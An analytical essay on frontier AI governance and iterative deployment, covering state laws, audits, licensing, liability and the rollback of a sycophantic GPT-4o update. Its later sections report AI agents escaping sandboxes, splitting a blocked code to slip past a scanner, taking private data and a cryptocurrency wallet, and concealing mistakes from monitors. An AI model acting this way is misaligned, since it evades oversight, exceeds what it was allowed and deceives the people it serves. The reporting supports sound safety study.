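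California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what precautions it takes if so, and how it uses outside assessors. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. The framework must cover models used only internally, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use. These duties could therefore apply to a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

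The law doesn't require particular results. A developer could report that a model had reached its threshold for dangerous abilities and release it anyway, if its framework allowed that. It could also change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Carmakers also certify their own cars, but the federal government sets the tests those cars must pass, including the one for braking.

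New York and Illinois largely copied California, with these differences:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

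*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's law also creates a state office that can require further reports. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

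The state laws are process rules, like the American rule that makes chemical plants analyse their own hazards. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach on the grounds that lawmakers may fix bad rules in place if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 therefore makes developers produce evidence that later laws can use.

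The incident reports may provide less evidence than this plan needs. Airlines report even minor faults, but California's SB 53 requires reports only of "critical" incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

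### Voluntary commitments in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that agencies must create a classified test of hacking ability to select models for this review. The test doesn't set a standard for releasing them. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order states it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for new models.

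Even so, ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models, and the company shut off both for every customer. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and to cooperate on future releases.

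The episode resembles the one in 1937, when the FDA used a rule about labels to seize the poisonous elixir. Export law let the government stop Anthropic's model, but no published standard specified how secure the model had to be. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety tests but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

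On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* adds that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

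At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed on the following dates (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These dates are voluntary too, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

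The Underwriters Laboratories label was also voluntary, but it showed that a product had met a written standard. The accord's auditors don't yet have such a standard.

### No limit on the risk

None of these rules sets a level of risk that a developer must measure and meet before release. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit each kind of catastrophic failure to one in a billion flight hours. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

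Suppose one developer's models have a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe each year, and another's have a one in 10,000 chance. Over ten years, the first developer has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and the second about 0.1%. Both risks could count as material, and the law would require the same documents from both developers.

New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The version of its RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to test whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, although according to Mondaq it didn't quantify "unreasonable". The final version, signed in March 2026, replaced this with California's requirements for a framework and reports.

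Lawmakers would struggle to enforce a limit on catastrophes, because developers can't count events that have never happened. They could more easily limit failures that testers can count. For example, a law could require that a model give out dangerous biological instructions in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts by a specified team of attackers working for a specified time. The team might still miss a method that a better attacker would find, but the developer and the regulator could at least run the same test.

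### Should developers need a licence?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a draft federal law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build weapons or evade human control, and it would ban the most dangerous systems outright. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

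Others want a system closer to the one for medicines. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that drug companies must run clinical trials under FDA rules, while AI developers mostly test their products in private. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for public licensing, independent tests before deployment and legal power to stop dangerous activity. OpenAI asked in June for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

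These proposals differ in who has to prove what. Under drug law, a product stays off the market while doubts about it remain. A draft bill from Anthropic would instead make the government prove the case for halting a model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an independent evaluator would warn the Commerce Department of a risk of at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured, and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model. The EPA had a similar burden with older chemicals and rarely met it. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers could pay the evaluators. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies" that Congress should adopt.

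Howard, who compares AI models to pens and computers, thinks licensing would give a few companies too much power. He argues that people with full access to a model can study it, retrain it and use it to build a better one, while everyone else would get only a restricted service. Newcomers would need permission to compete, and the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Criminals and governments would also have more reason to steal the models.

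A more commercial version of this objection is common in 2026. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the big developers already have the safety teams and board committees that the White House accord describes, so a law based on the accord would mainly burden their smaller rivals. The newsletter reports that Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, sees the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors.

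Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as the three states do for their heaviest duties. They can't easily remove it for models that anyone can download, because users can strip out the safeguards. A licence that depended on safeguards would therefore amount to a ban on publishing those models. Rejecting licences wouldn't spread power widely either. Hatheway notes that private owners already hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that a few executives currently decide whether a model is safe enough. A licensing board would at least be accountable to an elected government.

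Opponents also point out that there is no agreed test to base a licence on. Nobody has an equivalent of a drug trial for a model with thousands of uses. Regulators could start with the few dangers that testers already measure, such as hacking ability, and leave other uses to the laws that cover them. Such a licence would be evidence about those dangers only, but customers might take it to mean that the model was safe for giving medical advice.

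Delay would have drawbacks too. An earlier draft of Trump's order allowed the government 90 days to review a model, and Trump worried that the order would weaken American companies in their race with China. If developers replace their models every six months, a 90-day review takes up half of a model's time at the frontier, and a 30-day review takes up a sixth. As with drugs, people could die because of a delay. But selected users can receive a model during the review, as Anthropic's partners did when they used Mythos Preview to repair software. This keeps some of the benefit and limits how many people could misuse the model, though Altman's complaint about who picks the customers would apply here too.

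### Independent auditors

An audit can provide more evidence than a developer's own report without requiring the government to approve each model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts receive secure access to confidential information, check a company's safety claims, and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

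Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At the second, they see more confidential material and assess risks across the company. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. So even a very good audit today can't rule out that a company is hiding something important.

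Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, when a company changes a model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Illinois will require an audit only once a year. If a developer releases a new model every three months, auditors could examine one in detail, and three more could then come out before the next audit. The auditors' conclusions about security or management would probably last longer than those about a particular model.

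Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that the Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and prohibits an auditor and the company it audits from having a financial interest in each other. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is fair when an auditor must judge whether a risk is acceptable, but much weaker when the auditor only checks whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether its monitoring covered every agent.

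An auditor that an AI developer hires and pays may lose the contract by being strict, whereas the Hartford company, as an insurer, lost money if its boiler inspections were lax. Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways of paying auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a public body to supervise the auditors. They also want governments to settle how insurance covers harm from AI, which might give insurers a reason to inspect developers as carefully as Hartford inspected boilers. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the government license the assessors instead of the models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

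### Liability after harm

Courts can punish careless developers even where no AI law applies. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the suit's two claims, neither of which depends on a rule written for AI. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or many people.

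Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The other remedies could cost OpenAI much more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

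A court ruling could also establish which precautions the law expects, as *MacPherson* and *Larsen* did for carmakers. Judges can do this without a list of the model's uses, because they can examine the harm that occurred and ask whether the developer should have prevented it. Howard prefers liability to licensing, but would mostly hold the person who misuses a tool responsible rather than its maker. That distinction doesn't help OpenAI here, because the company was running its own agents.

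Liability works less well for the worst harms. Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion in damage could compensate its victims for at most a fifth of it. Its shareholders could lose only what they had invested, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them too little reason to prevent a disaster of that size.

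## When can safety be learned by releasing a technology and correcting it?

AI developers may release a model without proving that it is safe, so they find many of its faults only after people start using it. Makers of boilers, cars and software also learned this way, some causing much more harm than others. Learning this way works when each error does limited harm, somebody notices it and finds its cause, and the maker can correct it before it spreads. A chatbot that a company runs on its own computers often meets these conditions, but a highly capable agent may not, even if the company never releases it.

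### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote the best-known defence of learning from mistakes. Early in 1979 he published "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". Soon afterwards part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted, and critics could cite the accident as proof that he was wrong. Wildavsky (1979) replied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter written four days after the accident. He argued that people who want a guarantee against error before any trial are asking for knowledge that only trials can supply. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of most inventions are unreliable, and they become safer as people find and remove the faults.

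Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) adds that avoiding change can be dangerous too, since blocking a new product that has its own risks may leave a worse hazard in place. In the letter he also warned that guarding against every conceivable danger would cost so much that only large organisations could afford it. They would tend to respond to trouble in the same way, so a wrong response would do more damage. He preferred *resilience*, the ability to recover from trouble after it happens. For electricity, this meant relying on several sources, so that a problem with one wouldn't be a disaster.

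The steam engine is a weaker example than Wildavsky thought. Engineers did learn to build safe boilers, but it took them about a century, and boiler explosions killed thousands of people in that time. He wrote that "pioneers pay the costs of premature development", yet many of the dead were steamboat passengers who had no part in developing the technology. Engineers also learned little from the explosions until the Franklin Institute investigated them.

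### Why correction can come too late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Some public health experts objected at once, but they couldn't show how much harm small doses did. By the 1970s, when scientists could measure the damage to children, companies had designed engines and refineries around leaded petrol. The United States didn't completely ban it for ordinary cars until 1996.

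Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong. An AI company can put an older model back in service within a day, which is far easier than rebuilding a refinery. But customers get used to a model, which can make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

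Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable also challenges trial and error. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each problem was manageable alone. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* describes such accidents as seemingly unrelated events that suddenly combine.

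In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow called a system *complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators don't expect, and *tightly coupled* if trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Engineers can prevent the combination of failures that caused the last accident, but a system with thousands of parts has many other possible combinations. Perrow therefore wanted to abandon nuclear power. That judgement looks doubtful now, since coal pollution has killed far more people than nuclear power has. His idea of coupling is still useful, because designers can often make a system less tightly coupled. After automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices in 2010, regulators introduced new "circuit breakers" that pause trading and give people time to find out what is wrong.

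### Harms that cannot be undone

People cannot learn from an error that leaves no one able to correct it. This is the main argument for *precaution*, which means acting against a serious danger before there is proof. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

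Multiplying deaths by their probability leaves out whether people will be able to learn from early accidents and prevent later ones. Suppose that one technology will kill 100 people a year for ten years unless somebody corrects it, and another has one chance in 1,000 of killing a million people at once. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 in both cases. If investigators find the cause of the yearly deaths after the first year and the maker removes it, the first technology kills only 100 people. For the second, the expected number is still 1,000, because there is nothing to investigate until the disaster has happened. Wildavsky thought extra caution was redundant because anyone who assesses a risk properly already gives more weight to worse outcomes, so a further safety margin would count their severity twice. But spending more to prevent a disaster like the second isn't double counting,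 because the expected number of deaths doesn't account for the missing chance to learn and correct.

Precaution is also flawed, because people can imagine an irreversible disaster for almost any new technology. Refusing a technology can do irreversible harm too, such as when a patient dies before a drug arrives. Someone who wants to block a technology should therefore describe how the disaster would happen and give some evidence that it could.

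Wildavsky accepted part of this argument. In the letter he was willing to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leave the rest to resilience, and in his book he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He and the supporters of precaution disagreed mainly about how many dangers society should guard against in advance.

### The price of finding a rare fault

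Suppose an AI model has a fault that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a trial of n conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

which is about 10% for 10,000 conversations. For a million conversations it is more than 99.99%, and the fault will appear about ten times. If the developer had skipped the trial and gone straight to a billion conversations a day, the fault would have appeared about 10,000 times on the first day.

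Whether ten failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each could do. Ten wrong dates for old films do almost no harm, but ten wrong drug doses might hurt someone, so the developer should have pharmacists look for that fault in test conversations before release. If the failure is useful help with a biological weapon, even one could be too many, and a public trial is never an acceptable way to find it. Who is at risk also matters, since an agent's mistake can hurt someone who has never used the agent.

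This calculation assumes that the developer notices every failure. If it notices only a share q of them, and wants a 95% chance of noticing at least one, the trial has to be long enough to produce about 3/q failures. For the same fault, that gives:

| Share of failures noticed | Conversations needed | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 million | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 million | 3,000 |

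A rarer fault would take more conversations to discover, but the last column would stay the same. So the number of people a fault affects before it is discovered depends on how visible it is and hardly at all on its rarity. A burst boiler is easy to notice. Vioxx did much more damage than the poisonous elixir of 1937 partly because its victims looked like ordinary heart patients.

Some faults in AI products are just as hard to see. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a program that the company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It used data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to detect cases that doctors already knew about. A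 doctor who sees one missed case can't tell that the program misses most of them, so somebody has to collect and compare cases to find the fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison between self-driving cars and social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, even though billions of people have used them for years.

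AI may help developers notice more failures. Researchers at OpenAI had reasoning models look through conversations for signs that a user was reacting to a bad answer. OpenAI reports that the models could identify misbehaviour even when users were unaware of it, and that more capable models did this better. If such a monitor raised the share of failures noticed from one in 1,000 to one in ten, about a hundred times fewer people would encounter each fault before it was discovered. But the monitor relies on users' reactions, so it may miss bad advice that a user happily follows.

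### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of trial and error *iterative deployment*. It releases AI systems in steps and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. The company was more cautious in 2019, when it initially released only a weaker version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to produce misinformation. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls that fear overblown.

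OpenAI used to think that AI would change suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world, according to a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. In that case, all developers could do beforehand was practise, by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that, if this is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

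After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. Researchers working only in a laboratory might have kept preparing for the wrong dangers. But OpenAI has a commercial reason to urge release, just as Watt and Edison had one to urge caution. Its argument for release also depends on each new system being similar enough to the last for the lessons to apply.

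### The sycophancy rollback

The best example of a successful correction involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing people. It flattered them and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

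Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have been just as misleading, because it would still have measured whether users liked the model's answers, and the fault was that its answers were too agreeable.

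By Sunday, public reactions had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. None of these users had to install anything, whereas PHP's developers had to wait for administrators to install their fixes.

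OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, and decided that a problem with a model's behaviour could stop a launch even when the measured results were good. It also planned to let interested users try some updates early. So the company corrected its method of testing as well as the model. Subtler faults may be harder to correct after release. People noticed this one within days because the flattery was often absurd. A model that was only a little too agreeable might have stayed in service for months, and it would have been hard to trace a bad decision about a job or a marriage to it.

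### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader argument for learning after release. They think AI's risks are too hard to identify before deployment for precaution or risk analysis to work well, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are mostly guesses because there are no similar past events to base them on. They would rather make society better at limiting harm when it occurs. That requires preparation, such as systems for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, early warning of new dangers, and help for defenders who want to use AI to find weaknesses in their own software.

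Like Wildavsky, Narayanan and Kapoor value variety. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can use it against all of them, as people who wrote computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies.

They also expect organisations to trust AI with important work only after it has done well at less important work. For example, if someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. Self-driving cars have developed roughly this way. Companies spent two decades moving from easy conditions to harder ones, and the more careful companies did better commercially. Cruise lost its licence after safety problems and fell behind its competitor Waymo.

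The robot example assumes that early mistakes are small and that the robot can't hide them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before anyone had given them important work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to publish models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change their policies. Most of their other proposals would be useful whichever view of AI is right. Incident reports, for instance, would help people learn from small failures and might give some warning of large ones.

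In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak also emphasises detection, arguing that developers can investigate suspicious use without refusing honest users and learn about new dangers before they do great damage. But he doubts that AI will become safe the way flying did. Airlines took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and he thinks AI could change in a decade as much as transport did between the bicycle and the spaceship. Airlines could also measure progress by counting fatal crashes, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in about as many ways as people can.

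### Models that leave before the lesson arrives

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, questions the whole sequence of building a product, testing it, and then releasing it or sending it back. The first reason is that an AI system's behaviour in tests doesn't reliably show how it will behave later. In one experiment, people trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, judging its attempts by what they saw on camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

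In research on simulated evolution, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant in a separate environment and deleting the fast ones. The organisms eventually reproduced faster anyway, because they had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing while in it. This happened without any intent to deceive, because the test removed every fast organism it could detect.

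This is also a problem for correction after release. When a developer notices bad behaviour and changes the model, the change may remove the behaviour or only make it harder to notice. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Mowshowitz similarly argued that developers can use failures to find the underlying problem, but are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch each failure as it appears.

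Korzekwa's second reason is that an AI system can do harm before anyone deploys it, by escaping the environment where developers train and test it. This was mostly a prediction in early 2023, and the break-ins in the summer of 2026 confirmed it. People could repair the damage from those break-ins, but Korzekwa was also worried about permanent harm. Korzekwa still thought product rules might be useful alongside rules that start during development.

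Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, removes the last step of trial and error, which is withdrawing a faulty version. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o because it controlled every copy. A developer that has published a model can release a better version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the weights does help with the earlier steps, because more researchers can look for faults and trace their causes. A developer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by offering a model as a service for several months before publishing it. But it would learn little from that trial about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

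Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was new in June 2026 and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September. Aircraft engineers rely on each design being much like the last. Some lessons about AI carry over. For example, a developer can run a test for sycophancy on every later model. Other lessons don't, because a more capable model may do things that earlier ones never did.

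OpenAI released Astra in steps. It judged that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability and at first gave only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricting access limits how many people can misuse the model while the company learns about it. It does less to limit what the model may do on its own, because a trusted tester can still lose control of an agent.

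### Keeping a model inside the company

A company that doubts a model is safe can decide not to sell it, but if its staff use the model, it is still deployed and can still cause accidents. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were still using it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for programming, agentic work and generating data.

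Internal use can be a good trial because a company can record everything the model does and switch it off without upsetting customers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it.

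In one task, the model was supposed to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only on the company's internal chat. The public competition that set the task told entrants to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to isolate it, then posted its results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a password-like code, so it split the code into two pieces and rejoined them later. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

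OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can stop it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

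OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, and for this model it did. But the company couldn't undo everything. Although it quickly closed the GitHub submission, other competitors had already seen the method, and at least six later record-breaking entries used it. That did no harm because the method was only for training a small model. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day it connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. It had learned to monitor one group of agents while others worked with fewer safeguards elsewhere in the company.

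The incidents OpenAI has disclosed since then show that it was slow to notice some failures. By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives the details. In one of the critical cases, an agent looking for public information entered an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and didn't tell its testers. In a less serious case, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and paid for something with it. OpenAI didn't identify the payment until September, the month it released the next model.

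If nobody notices a failure, training may also reinforce it. In the second critical case, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another AI model graded the answers and marked some correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained the data. A developer that trains a model on such grades rewards the break-in and makes another more likely.

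Models can also hide their errors. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, while in development, wrote notes reminding itself to conceal mistakes from users and, in some cases, to invent missing data.

As OpenAI pointed out, these cases can't show how often its models misbehave, because it chose which ones to publish. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. OpenAI has disclosed more than many companies would, so a short list from another developer might only mean that the developer had looked less carefully. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that there may have been much worse incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

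Millions of customers may notice a fault in a model on public sale, but if the model stays inside the company, outsiders may never hear of the fault unless the model attacks one of them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws wouldn't cover the kind of events OpenAI had been disclosing. An AI company can therefore keep most of what it learns to itself.

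On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release their companies' strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the story, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' discussions. They worried that training teaches models to cheat on tests, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

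Anonymous sources may not be typical of the staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the companies didn't dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

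Another option under discussion is to offer the strongest models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical products. Customers would get some of the benefit, and developers would have fewer uses to monitor. The developers' staff would presumably still use the full model, often with access to the company's code and computers, where a failure could do the most damage.

Stopping training would prevent such failures, but it would also be trial without error in Wildavsky's sense. Developers would learn less about how to control capable models, and other people would lose tools that could find software flaws or design drugs. But Wildavsky made an exception for the most dangerous evils. Whether it covers the next generation of models depends on whether people could recover from that generation's first serious failure. People have recovered from the failures so far, but that is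 weak evidence that they could recover from this one.
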